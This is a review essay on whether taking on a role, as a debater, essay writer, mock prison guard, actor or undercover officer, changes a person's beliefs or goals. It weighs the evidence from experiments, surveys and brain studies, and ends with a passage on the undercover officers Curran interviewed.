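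## People given a role by lot: debaters, essay writers and mock prison guards

A lawyer who has spent twenty years defending landlords may well take their side in private. Perhaps the work changed her, or she chose it because she already sympathised with landlords. Comparing people who chose a role with people who didn't can't separate these explanations. If researchers assign the role by lot, the people who get it and the people who don't should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the assignment.

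A role assigned by lot can still affect people in several ways. Someone who has to argue for landlords looks for arguments in their favour and wants to persuade her audience. She may bring her opinions into line with what she has said, or follow instructions about how to behave. She may also imagine being a landlord, which is the only one of these that involves simulating anyone. Drawing lots does not separate these causes, so it matters what else the researchers varied and when they measured the effects.

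### Debaters who draw their side

At university debating competitions, a draw decides which side each team argues. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele used this draw to study whether people persuade themselves of a position they have to defend. They surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, on 19 motions. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and answered a survey. They then debated for about an hour and answered another survey before the judges announced the result.

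One motion expressed regret that the EU had introduced free movement. Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. A high percentage in the poll would help the proposers. Debaters also estimated the chance that proposers would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in themselves. They then allocated up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

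Debaters could win a cash prize for their answers to the first two questions, under a rule that generally made it best to report what they believed. If a debater put the probability that a statement was true at r per cent, her chance of winning was 1 − (R − r/100)², where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. An answer of 70% gave her a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false.

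The table shows how far apart the two sides' average answers were.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposers (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the proposers' case (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donation to the proposers' cause (nine steps) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Before anyone knew the motions, the two sides' factual beliefs did not differ. After 15 minutes of preparation, the sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both belief and confidence. Both sides had moved, in opposite directions, so the average debater shifted by only about half that gap. The sides' beliefs did not converge after an hour of hearing each other's arguments. The gap in confidence seems to have widened, but the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online competitions, where the gap had already been 6.9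 points beforehand.

Debaters came to think better of their case, but their donations, which come closest to measuring what they wanted, barely changed. The gap in donations was not significant before the debate and only just significant afterwards. Online debaters answered the donation question last and in a hurry, which may have hidden an effect, but even at the in-person competitions the gap before the debate was less than a third of a step.

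The shift in beliefs outlasted the debate. On the second day of the online competitions, a final survey repeated the factual questions from the start of the tournament. The gap was still 80% as large as right after the debates, although the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion in between. By comparison, changes in how people described themselves after simulating a friend had mostly faded within two days. Nobody surveyed the debaters again after the tournament.

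Debaters with more years of experience shifted less in their factual beliefs (about 4 points, against 10 for the others), but just as much in their confidence. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, although being less accurate than the judges lost debaters about €2 in expected winnings on a €50 question. The judges predicted the shift fairly well, so experienced people in debating know about it.

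The effects on the debaters averaged 0.18 standard deviations across three measures, compared with an average of 0.87 for similar effects in laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals favour large effects and that laboratory researchers pick topics likely to produce them.

### Looking for arguments or wanting to win

The gap appeared before anyone had spoken, so the debaters were not simply standing by what they had said in public. That leaves the search for arguments and the wish to win as the most likely causes.

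On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In the researchers' statistical model, this imbalance accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. These figures are uncertain because the researchers did not control how many arguments each debater found, and someone who already likes a case will find more arguments for it. During the online debates, the share of arguments favouring a debater's own side fell from 57.0% to 54.5% but the gap in confidence did not shrink, so the number of arguments can't be the whole explanation.

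A negotiation experiment separates the two causes better. In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a settlement from opposite sides of a fictitious court case. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and others afterwards. Everyone wanted a good settlement, but partners who knew their roles while reading disagreed more about what would be fair than partners who learned them later, by 1.09 standard deviations. A 2019 replication found a difference of 0.65. Reading the evidence with a side in mind therefore adds to any effect of wanting to win.

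The wish to persuade does matter, though. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment by two of the researchers who studied the debaters. Participants took an intelligence test and bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability were about 6 percentage points more confident before they had tried to persuade anyone. The prospect of persuading may have led them to look for evidence in their own favour, so the wish to persuade and the search for evidence probably work together.

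### Speakers and listeners

Irving Janis and Bert King had begun this line of research in 1954 by comparing speaking with listening. In small groups, each student used a prepared outline to give an informal talk on one of three topics and listened to other students' talks on the other two. The outlines argued for forecasts more extreme than the students' own, such as that most cinemas would soon close. Speakers and listeners encountered the same basic arguments, so any extra change in the speakers had to come from presenting them.

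On two of the three topics, speakers moved further towards the forecast than listeners did. On the third, the two groups differed little, and Janis and King noticed that its speakers had mostly kept to the outline instead of adding points of their own. In a follow-up two years later, they found that students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read a script aloud.

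The readers also spoke in favor of the position, so doing that was not enough to produce the larger change seen in the improvisers. Improvisers had to find arguments and examples they thought would be convincing. The comparison with readers doesn't rule out that improvisers also tried harder to persuade.

### An essay in favour of higher fees

In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed another cause, cognitive dissonance, which is the unpleasant tension people feel when they act against their opinions. They can relieve it by changing the opinion. In 1959, he and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Students who received $1 for saying so later rated the task more highly than those who received $20, supposedly because $20 was enough to justify the lie.

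Later researchers varied freedom of choice instead of pay. If Festinger's followers were right, a student who agrees to write against her own view should change her mind more than one who is told to. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter told some students to begin, but reminded others that the choice was theirs and asked if they were willing. A third group also had a free choice, but suggested other policies to the committee. Most laboratories had asked students for their opinions on fees at least a week earlier.

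On a scale from 1 to 9, support for higher fees rose by 1.00 among students who could refuse and by 0.97 among those who were ordered to comply. Having a choice made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11). Vaidis and colleagues based their experiment on one from 1983, in which the reported difference was 2.40, with ten students in each group.

Support for higher fees rose by 0.47 points among students who wrote about other policies. Arguing for higher fees added about another half a point, or 0.31 standard deviations. The students who argued for the increase still strongly opposed it, with average support of about 2.6 out of 9.

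Critics objected that students who were given an order still felt fairly free. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for students given a choice. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that nine earlier studies found even more perceived freedom in the group given an order and were still counted as support for the theory. But they accept that modern consent forms, which stress that taking part is voluntary, might have weakened the contrast between the two groups.

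It is less clear why the essay changed opinions. Students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted than the third group, as Festinger would expect, but among those given a free choice, the students who felt most conflicted ended up least favourable to the increase. This counts against the idea that people changed their minds to relieve discomfort. They may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, or inferred an opinion from what they saw themselves writing, as Daryl Bem's theory suggests. Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort is evidence against Bem's theory, but it could be a side effect of an unpleasant task. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to add a group who only read another student's arguments, like Janis and King's listeners.

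None of these experiments required participants to imagine being another person. A debater can defend private armies, and a student can list reasons for higher fees, without imagining someone who holds that view. Some participants probably imagined such a person anyway, but the researchers did not vary whether they did, so the experiments can't show whether simulation has any additional effect. They do show that people can move towards a position without being told to simulate anyone who holds it. If an actor or an undercover officer comes to share some of a character's opinions, months of arguing for them may be enough to explain the change.

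### The guards at Stanford

The Stanford prison experiment is the best-known study claimed to show that a role can take people over. In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his team randomly assigned 24 college students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in the basement of Stanford's psychology department. They planned a two-week experiment but stopped it after six days. In *Philip Zimbardo’s Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2018), Zimbardo describes guards who punished prisoners with long bouts of push-ups, restricted their food and, on the fifth night, made them simulate sodomy. He concluded that the students had gradually taken on the identities they were given, even though they knew it was an experiment.

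Random assignment makes it unlikely that the guards were crueller than the prisoners to begin with, but it doesn't show that either group was typical. In 2007, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found that an advertisement for a study of "prison life" attracted more aggressive and less empathetic volunteers than the same advertisement without those words. Random assignment also can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the instructions, because the experimenters briefed the guards as a group.

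Thibault Le Texier studied the archive of the Stanford prison experiment and reported in 2019 that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat prisoners. Nobody had told the guards that they were subjects too, so they could think of themselves as the researchers' assistants. The idea for the experiment came partly from a mock prison that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had run three months before. Le Texier also found that participants were almost never completely immersed in the situation.

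He drew other researchers' attention to a recording in which David Jaffe, the student who acted as warden, urged a reluctant guard to be "tough" and told him that making the place seem like a prison depended largely on how the guards behaved. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019) published the transcript. In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, they argue that giving people the role of guard did not by itself make them cruel. A guard who turned tough after such a talk may have wanted to help the researchers, much as a patient who copies a doctor's salute may want to cooperate with the examination.

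Zimbardo replies that by "tough" Jaffe meant firm and involved, and that real prisons put far more pressure on their staff. He also says that the team banned physical force, that no guard was domineering during the first two shifts, and that several became much harsher only after the prisoners rebelled on the second day. Some stayed "good guards" throughout, which he takes as evidence that the cruel ones acted on their own initiative.

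Zimbardo's point about timing is fair, since the briefing alone can't explain why the guards changed when they did. The good guards help his case less. They show that the instructions didn't determine how a guard behaved, but they had the same role as the cruel guards, so the role didn't determine it either. Zimbardo also cites a 1979 Australian experiment in which researchers ran several mock prisons under different regimes and concluded that hostility came mainly from the regime. That supports him against people who blame the guards' characters. But a regime includes rules about how guards should behave, so the result doesn't show that the role is enough to produce hostility without those rules.

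### A prison where the guards lost

Reicher and Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, report a very different outcome. For a BBC television series, they randomly divided men into guards and prisoners and observed them for eight days in a specially built institution. The researchers did not act as prison governors or coach the guards to be tough. The guards never identified with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overcame them.

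Zimbardo denies that this was a replication. The men knew that their families and colleagues would see them on national television, they wore microphones all the time, and the researchers often intervened, for instance by letting prisoners compete for promotion to guard. These are good reasons not to attribute the difference between the two studies to coaching alone. Still, having the title and authority of guards did not make the BBC guards act the part.

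Later in 2018, both teams signed a joint statement, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues). It calls the two experiments "one-trial demonstration studies" and attributes the participants' behaviour to many factors, including roles, leadership, group pressure and individual differences.

The Stanford guards' cruelty, whatever its cause, would count as role capture only if the role also governed how they behaved elsewhere. They left after eight-hour shifts, so the best evidence would be how they treated people at home, but the well-known incidents all took place in the mock prison.

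One guard, David Eshelman, whom the prisoners nicknamed "John Wayne", said afterwards that he had based his performance on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*. He went further each night, well beyond what anyone had asked of him. He may have got carried away with the character, enjoyed his power over the prisoners, or tried to give the researchers something to study. He became a guard by lot but chose the character himself, so even here it is impossible to tell how much he already resembled the warden.

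## Actors and impersonators

David Eshelman spent less than a week playing a guard inspired by a film. Professional actors may play the same character every night for months, and many prepare by working out what the character wants in each scene. If simulating another person's motives can change the simulator, actors should be among the people most likely to show the effect.

Actors have long disagreed about whether they should feel their characters' emotions. In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot argued in *The Paradox of Acting* that the best actors do not. He thought that actors who did risked getting lost on stage, while detached actors stayed in control. The Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski wanted actors to live through a play as if its events were happening to them. A Gresham College lecture describes his technique of emotional memory, in which actors recall an incident from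 their own lives that resembles the character's situation. In the United States, Lee Strasberg built his "Method" on such techniques, and people now use "method acting" loosely for any attempt to become the character.

Not all of these techniques involve simulating the character. An actress who uses emotional memory to play Juliet's grief is crying over something in her own past, so she does not have to want anything Juliet wants. Method training comes closer to simulation when students work out a character's objectives and the obstacles to them.

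### What actors feel on stage

The psychologist Elly Konijn put Diderot's question to working actors. She surveyed 114 of them in the Netherlands and Flanders in 1991 and 227 in the United States in 1995. Each actor recalled a scene from a recent performance and rated how strongly the character had felt each emotion on a list. In a separate part of the questionnaire, the actors rated how strongly they had felt the same emotions themselves.

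The characters were much more disgusted, anxious and angry than the people playing them. Actors and characters had similar levels of pleasure and cheerfulness on average, but the actors who enjoyed themselves most were not the ones playing the happiest characters. Tenderness was the main exception, as Dutch-speaking actors who played more tender characters also felt more tender.

The actors mostly felt concentration, challenge and confidence. Konijn calls these task emotions because they come from the job of performing. Actors reported much the same feelings just before they went on. She had also measured the heart rates of amateur actors, which reached 180 beats a minute during monologues, compared with about 140 for a parachutist about to jump. The amateurs' hearts sped up when they came on stage and slowed when they left, whatever the character was supposed to be feeling.

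Even among the actors who had tried hardest to involve themselves in the part, as method actors do, Konijn found that the actors' emotions mostly did not match the character's. For the Americans in this group, only anger and tenderness were clearly linked between actor and character, and the actors' anger was weaker than the characters'. These results rely on memory, and Konijn counted only correlations above 0.60 as strong, so some actors may have felt a fainter version of what they played.

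In a later questionnaire, analysed in *The Survey and Its Results*, 333 actors answered questions about their relationship to their characters. About two-thirds rejected the idea that stage emotions only need to look real, and about two-thirds denied that an actor must be angry whenever the character is. When asked whose anger is present on stage, 83% chose "the character's anger" over "my own anger".

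These answers fit Alvin Goldman's view that a simulator labels the state she undergoes as somebody else's, though they seem to conflict. One respondent described really feeling with her character while "the puppetmaster part of my brain" reminded her to stay focused. Her decoupling seems to have worked, at least during the performance. But the question about anger offered only two answers, so it can't show how firmly actors keep the label.

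### Answering as Romeo or Juliet

Questionnaires depend on what actors notice about themselves. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, looked for changes in the brain instead. Their participants were 14 theatre students and one graduate in Canada (11 women and four men), all trained in an approach derived from Stanislavski's. Before the day of the scan, they rehearsed a speech from the balcony scene and practised "hot-seating", in which an actor improvises answers to questions in character.

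In the scanner, participants answered hypothetical questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?" They had six seconds to think about each question and twelve to answer it silently. In one scan they answered as themselves, and in another they said what a close friend would do. In a third they answered as themselves but in a British accent. In the fourth, the men answered as Romeo and the women as Juliet, after taking about a minute on average to get into character. They later gave themselves 7.5 out of 10 for how fully they had been in character.

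The table compares the other three conditions with answering as oneself. The precuneus is a region towards the back of the brain.

| Condition | Speaking as | Midline frontal activity | Precuneus activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Self, about "he" or "she" | Lower in the lower part | No increase |
| British accent | Self, as "I" | Lower in both parts, but less than in character | No increase |
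| Romeo or Juliet | Character, as "I" | Lower in both parts | Higher |

Brown and colleagues suggest that the fall in frontal activity may represent a "loss of self", because earlier studies had linked the regions involved to thinking about oneself. They compare acting to a deliberate form of possession, in which the character takes the actor's place.

The fall in activity can't by itself show that somebody has stopped being himself, because activity fell in much the same regions in the accent condition, where participants kept their own identities and opinions. The researchers had told them not to imagine being British and to give the same answers as they normally would, and had checked during training that they could do this. Activity in the lower part also fell when participants thought about a friend, which nobody would call losing oneself.

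Brown and colleagues take the accent result as support for their view. They argue that a person has only one voice and one body, so using them to imitate someone leaves less for the self. That may be true, but the "self" in this argument includes a habitual way of speaking, which an actor could give up for an evening without giving up any of her aims.

Task difficulty is another, more ordinary explanation. Parts of the frontal midline become less active when people turn from resting to a task, and the drop may be larger when the task is harder. Inventing Juliet's answers or keeping up an accent is probably harder than answering as oneself. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that participants had to make up their answers in character but were more familiar with their answers for themselves and their friends.

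We also can't tell from lower activity whose wishes are guiding an answer. Nicolle and colleagues found that the lower region tracked the values of whichever person's preferences were guiding the current choice, and it might track Romeo's values while being less active overall.

In the only earlier scanning study of this kind, by Ames and colleagues, people who were not actors imagined being a stranger. Activity in the lower region fell less than when they thought about a stranger from outside. Brown and colleagues expected the same pattern but found a larger fall for Romeo and Juliet than for the friend. The two results therefore conflict on whether imagining being someone resembles thinking about oneself more or less than ordinary perspective-taking does.

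The precuneus is a better marker of acting, because it was more active when the actors were in character than in any other condition, including the accent. Brown and colleagues link the precuneus to attention and suggest that actors divide their attention between being themselves and being somebody else. This fits the surveys better than a loss of self does, since an actor whose attention is divided still keeps track of who she is.

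The study measured nothing after the role ended. The four scans came in random order, so some participants answered as themselves after answering as Romeo or Juliet, and those answers might have shown some carry-over. But participants answered silently, and the questions differed between scans, so the researchers could not compare the answers.

### Hearing one's own name

An actor in a brain scanner has to lie still, so she can't use her face and body as she would on stage. Greaves, Pinti and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Theater Neuroscience*, had actors rehearse in a theatre studio while wearing caps that use near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Six actors from Flute Theatre, a London company, worked in pairs and produced 19 sets of recordings. They performed short scenes from *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and, for comparison, walked around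 the room and read Shakespearean prologues aloud. Occasionally a loudspeaker called out one of their names, which they were supposed to ignore.

People normally respond more strongly to their own name than to someone else's. One measuring point on the cap showed this difference while the actors walked or read. At another, they responded to their own names while walking or reading but not while acting. Greaves and colleagues considered this consistent with a suppressed sense of self. In October 2024, however, team members told The Psychologist that they had wanted to see whether actors suppress their sense of self and had found that they do.

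The evidence is much weaker than that. Actors frown and raise their eyebrows a lot, which probably helped to ruin the signal near the middle of the forehead, where the researchers most wanted to look. They made five comparisons at each of the 14 remaining points, without correcting for the number of tests. If neither the names nor the acting had any effect, three or four of the 70 tests should come out significant by chance, and only two did in the main analysis.

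Even if the result were reliable, divided attention could explain it, because an actor who has to catch her partner's eye at the right moment has less attention to spare for a loudspeaker. These actors also swapped roles after two or three run-throughs, so they had little time to take on any one character.

Greaves (2026), reviewing the field in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, still bases the case for self-suppression on these two studies. Greaves reports that researchers are now repeating the Romeo and Juliet experiment as part of a drama therapy project.

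### What actors take home

*Acting and Personality-Change* (Hannah and colleagues, 1994) gives better evidence that a part can change an actor. Fourteen student actors in a production completed a personality checklist before rehearsals, halfway through them, during the run and a month after it ended. The researchers compared each student's profile on 22 scales with their character's. During rehearsals and performances, the students' descriptions of themselves became more like their characters. The researchers had expected students to resemble their characters from the start, but found no support for this.

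The director does not seem to have cast students for their resemblance to their parts, which makes one kind of selection unlikely. But there was no comparison group of students who studied the play without acting in it. Meyer and colleagues found that people's descriptions of themselves shift slightly after they merely think about what someone else is like. Actors also look for things they have in common with a character. A shy student who has spent weeks searching for her bold side may describe herself as bold without treating anyone differently. The finding about the students covers only the rehearsals and the run, so it doesn't establish a lasting change.

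Small studies of professionals are less consistent. Three actors rehearsing *A Streetcar Named Desire* did not come to see themselves as more like their characters. Hammond and Edelman followed two professionals for over a year, and only one came to resemble the character more.

Interviews also suggest that actors differ in how much control they have over a role's effect on them. In 1999, Suzanne Burgoyne and two colleagues reported that the boundary between self and role can blur for student actors. For *Living the Lives of Others* (2023), Hatami interviewed ten male stage professionals. Their roles tended to affect their sense of identity, though some had more control over this than others. In another interview study that Hatami reviews, actors sometimes wished to keep a character's better qualities. Such a wish could change an actor, but it reflects the actor's own judgement of what is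 worth keeping.

Hatami quotes a screen actor from a 2021 study who said that a co-star grabbed and kissed her before she had said her last line. He wasn't supposed to, and he seemed surprised when she complained. If her account is right, his character's wish led him to do something he hadn't planned. But he did it during a love scene, where it suited the part, so this would be momentary carry-over.

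Some actors develop feelings for the person playing their partner. An interviewee in the theatre magazine Intermission wonders how many co-stars get together because they have been acting like a couple. But co-stars also spend weeks in close contact with an attractive colleague, which often leads to romance between people who aren't acting.

The evidence from famous actors is anecdotal. Basil Rathbone supposedly gave up playing Sherlock Holmes because he feared losing his identity to the detective, and Debra Winger reportedly slept in the hospital bed from *Terms of Endearment*. Such stories match what people already believe about actors and make good publicity. Medical Xpress (2017) repeats an acting teacher's more informative story about a gentle, polite student who became rude and aggressive while playing a man in a re-enactment. This could be role capture if he behaved that way outside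 rehearsals, but it is one teacher's recollection, and nobody measured his behaviour before or after.

### Who becomes an actor

People aren't randomly assigned to acting careers, so actors may have differed from other people before they played any part. *In the Wings* (Arias, 2019) reviews research in which professional actors suffer more from depression and anxiety than the public. Actors also face frequent rejection and unreliable pay, as Hatami's interviewees pointed out, which could make them miserable whatever parts they play.

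Paula Thomson and Victoria Jaque expected that acting out other people's conflicts would help actors come to terms with their own. According to Backstage's *Are Actors More Emotionally Vulnerable?*, they found that actors tended to be more self-aware and secure than a comparison group but no better at getting over trauma or loss. Actors were more likely to become confused or fall silent when asked about traumatic events. Thomson and Jaque could not tell whether acting had made the actors more vulnerable or whether vulnerable people are drawn to acting.

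The same problem affects research on dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. Student actors tend to be more prone to fantasy and easier to hypnotise than other people. Someone who gets lost in imaginary worlds may take up acting for that reason, so a high score on a test of dissociation need not result from playing characters.

Many actors describe watching themselves from outside as they perform. Konijn attributes this partly to divided attention and partly to practice, since an actor who has rehearsed a part thoroughly can play much of it without thinking. Novelists whose characters seem to act on their own may be having a similar experience.

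Some roles seem to harm the actors who play them. Mark Seton, who observed actor training, found that scenes such as playing a rape victim could traumatise actors who had never experienced anything like it. But an actor can absorb a victim's terror without adopting anyone's goals. Evidence about actors who play the attacker would be more relevant to whether actors adopt their characters' goals, because an actor would normally reject the attacker's.

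### Leaving a role

Actors have exercises for leaving a character behind, which suggests that they can't always do so unaided. Susana Bloch taught actors to produce emotions by copying their outward signs, and she added a "step-out procedure" in which actors breathe deeply to regain control. Konijn doubted the physiological evidence for it. Deep breathing can change heart rate and blood pressure, so a calmer body doesn't prove that a character's emotion has gone.

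Many actors have to find their own ways to leave a role. In interviews that Hatami cites, one actor described going somewhere quiet while getting out of costume and using techniques learned in therapy rather than from acting teachers. Another remembered rushing out of the theatre, sometimes still wearing some make-up.

The time an actor spends in a role may matter too. A director of nomadic theatre, which draws on legends and sagas, told a researcher that his own actors can prepare in five minutes, while Western actors think about their roles from the moment they wake up, which he considered unhealthy.

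An actor whose heart has been racing in front of an audience will take a while to settle whatever her role, so needing to wind down does not show that the character has changed her. An older study of actors before and after performances found that changes in how they saw themselves had more to do with performing than with the character. Hatami's interviewees also felt a loss when a run ended. They may have missed the character, but they had also lost the company of the cast and a regular job.

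### Copying from the outside

An impersonator can be convincing without any of this preparation. In 2013, Carolyn McGettigan and colleagues had people recite the openings of nursery rhymes in their normal voices, in foreign accents, and while impersonating celebrities or people they knew. They wrote in The Conversation that both accents and impersonations increased activity in left frontal areas that help plan speech.

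Impersonations also activated areas further back in the brain more than accents did. McGettigan and colleagues suggested that this was because copying a particular person's voice draws on knowledge about that person. But speakers reciting a nursery rhyme don't have to decide what to say, so the relevant knowledge may just be how the person sounds. Someone can recite "Humpty Dumpty" as Arnold Schwarzenegger without knowing what he wants.

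Myers, Olson and Scapetis-Tycer (2024), in *Individual Differences in Accent Imitation*, had people imitate three accents and found that success was related to how well they perceived music and articulated speech. It was also related to their openness to experience and their attitudes towards the speakers.

Imitation can influence those attitudes in turn. *Accent imitation positively affects language attitudes* reports that people think better of an accent's speakers after imitating it. This is a mild carry-over from outward copying alone, though a person can like someone better without wanting what that person wants. Adank and colleagues had earlier found that imitating an unfamiliar accent helped people understand it against background noise. So copying how someone speaks can help a person work out what the speaker is saying, which is a kind of prediction that doesn't require sharing the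 speaker's motives.

Actors also work from the outside. Performers in kabuki and commedia dell'arte learn set gestures, and the character's inner life is supposed to follow from them, if it follows at all. In *The dynamic mask*, Berry and Brown (2021) measured how professional actors change their faces to suit different types of character. Audiences often recognise posed emotions more easily than spontaneous ones. In a study by Stern and Lewis, method actors controlled their sweating better than other actors did, but three directors did not judge their emotional expressions to be any better. An actor can apparently convince an audience that she is furious without feeling it.

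An actor with a fixed script doesn't have to work out what the character will do, because the playwright has already decided. An impersonator who takes questions from the audience has to work out what the person would say, and so do actors who answer questions in character, an exercise called hot-seating. To do that well, they usually need to know what the person wants. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actress. If she has to predict what a drunk will do next as well as how he will slur, she will usually need to know what he wants too.

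But an imitator can know what someone wants without wanting it too. An actress could answer as Juliet by simulating her, or by remembering the play and reasoning about what a girl in Juliet's position would do. Brown and colleagues admit that their participants may have spent more effort working out what Romeo or Juliet would say than being in character. Accurate imitation in new situations therefore needs information about motives, but none of this evidence shows that the imitator has to share them.

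An experiment could test whether the acting method matters. One group of actors would learn a miser's part through voice and gesture, and another by imagining having his wishes. Both groups would then make real choices about money, out of character, on the same evening and again a month later. If only the second group became stingier, outward copying and the effort of performing could not explain the change.

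## Undercover police officers

During the Second World War, the actor Clifton James impersonated General Montgomery to mislead German intelligence about where the general was. He later wrote that he slipped into the role "so completely that to all intents and purposes I was General Montgomery". According to HuffPost UK's *Sleeping With the Enemy?*, by the psychiatrist Raj Persaud and the psychologist David Canter, he also complained that "Monty" kept reappearing after the operation ended.

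Like James, and unlike a stage actor, an undercover officer performs for people who don't know he is acting, and he may have to keep up the deception for months or years. In the simplest operations, according to Police1, plainclothes officers make a deal with a suspect and then identify themselves as they arrest him. An officer who goes deep undercover gets false documents and changes how he looks. Before he gathers any evidence, he may also build a "legend" by visiting places until people there know him by his false identity. *An Exploration of Well-being in Former Covert and Undercover Police Officers* (Curran, 2020) describes the British system, in which a cover officer looks after each undercover officer from day to day. But contact can be limited, and officers can't tell their families what they do.

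An undercover officer has no script, so he may simulate two people. One is the criminal he pretends to be, if he has to work out how such a man would talk his way out of trouble. The other is the person he is spying on. One of the former officers Curran interviewed said that to succeed "you had to understand the motivations of the people you were mingling with". Carry-over from simulating the criminal might make him behave like his persona, while carry-over from simulating his targets might give him their aims.

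The persona is often similar to the officer. In *Undercover Pressures* (Social Science Space, 2013), Canter cites the police psychologist Laurence Miller's view that officers have to model a persona on their own characteristics, which makes it harder to tell the two apart. Carry-over is also harder to detect, because the officer already shares many of the persona's traits.

### Three weeks of pretending

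James's story helped to inspire the closest thing to an experiment on this question. In *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents*, Girodo, Deck and Morrison (2002) studied 48 federal police officers during three weeks of undercover field exercises. Half trained as operators, who actively pose as somebody else, and half as coverpersons, who conceal their identities more passively. The officers were split between two classes, one that used hypnosis to help them visualise an alternative self and one that used imagination exercises to construct a false identity.

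Officers reported whether their false identity had appeared involuntarily outside the exercises, and whether they had seen other officers re-enact their own false identities. HuffPost UK reports that 66% of officers enacted a false identity outside an operational context. It doesn't explain whether that figure is based on officers' reports about themselves or about their colleagues, or how often an officer had to do it to be counted.

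Officers were more likely to report such reappearances if they had changed how they looked or scored higher on a questionnaire about dissociative experiences. Their colleagues' reports correlated with their own, which is better evidence than self-report alone. But people who train together talk to one another, so the two kinds of report may not be independent.

Girodo and colleagues expected operators to report more reappearances than coverpersons, but the operators did not. This is evidence against the idea that a persona returns because it was performed in front of others. The officers' colleagues did notice more false-identity behaviour in those who had visualised an undercover self in imagination exercises and tended to use the same technique in the field. Curran, summarising this work, also links reappearances to private rehearsal of the persona. We would expect this if simulating the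 persona has an effect of its own. The setting also rules out several other explanations, because the officers made no criminal friends and had little to fear during the three weeks of exercises.

The evidence is still thin. Each technique was taught to only one class, so any other difference between the classes, such as livelier trainees, could have produced the result. Officers who chose to use imagination in the field may already have been more prone to fantasy. The study also had no class that learned undercover work without visualising anyone. Trainees who spend three weeks learning to be somebody else might practise in the evenings or do what they think the course expects, as theories of role enactment suggest. An officer who had grown a beard for the part also wore it off duty, where it could remind him of the persona and affect how other people treated him.

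Girodo and colleagues measured how often the false identity appeared, not whether the officers wanted anything new. An officer who walks into a bar acting like a drug dealer may have no wish to sell drugs. If he can't help acting that way, the role has affected his behavior outside undercover work, but the study doesn't show how much control it had over him.

### After real operations

In *Undercover Policing* (1995), the psychiatrist Macleod followed 37 randomly selected officers in New Zealand who had worked undercover against real criminals. He assessed them within days of their operations ending and reviewed them after six months, one year and two years. He used clinical judgement rather than psychological tests and had no comparison group.

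When their operations ended, all the officers felt let down and had to face having betrayed their criminal friends. Even so, 59% had no difficulty returning to ordinary life, and another 24% recovered after counselling. The remaining 16%, or about six officers, had serious problems. One had post-traumatic stress disorder and one had major depression. The others struggled to regain their old identity and way of life as police officers.

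Those last cases sound most like role capture, but the description would also fit an officer who missed the excitement and freedom of undercover work. For *Vice Isn't Nice*, Pogrebin and Poole (1993) interviewed 40 current and former undercover officers in the Denver area. Some said that playing a criminal at work made it almost impossible to be their usual selves off duty. Others had trouble returning to their previous duties, especially because they had less autonomy, which they could resent without having adopted the values of the criminals they played.

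A systematic review, *Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers* (2025), shows how little research there is on real deployments. The reviewers searched four databases and found 365 records, but only six eligible studies, including those by Macleod, Curran, and Pogrebin and Poole. They excluded studies that simulated undercover work, so the training experiment did not qualify.

The review lists identity problems among the most common findings, along with anxiety, constant watchfulness and substance misuse. But its evidence on identity comes mainly from interviews and Macleod's clinical impressions, and it gives no reliable estimate of how common these problems are. Curran found fear of discovery in all five of his officers and identity problems in only some of them.

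In a 1986 survey by Farkas, 44% of undercover officers were excessively suspicious during their assignments, and 19.5% were afterwards. Alcohol abuse affected 19.5% during assignments and 12.5% afterwards. Nervous tension affected 39% during assignments. One might expect these stress-related problems in anyone who risks a beating if his story fails, whether or not he simulates another person.

Love and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared 254 current undercover officers, 239 former ones and 578 officers with no undercover experience. Current undercover officers had the fewest psychological symptoms and former ones the most, so the harm may appear only after an operation ends. But the three groups were different people. The former officers may have included many who left because they were not coping, and the current ones may have been unusually resilient to start with.

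Misconduct would be better evidence of officers taking on criminals' aims than anxiety would. Farkas found that former undercover officers had no more disciplinary offences than a matched group, but Girodo found that federal agents with more undercover assignments had more drug, alcohol and disciplinary problems. Those agents had also had more opportunities to misbehave, and some may have kept volunteering because they liked taking risks.

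### Lucy, the addict and the convert

Three of Curran's five officers responded very differently to similar work. One woman attributed her fears on the job to her persona, Lucy. "I could leave it there, that's Lucy, that's not me", she told Curran. Alvin Goldman thinks simulators use this kind of label.

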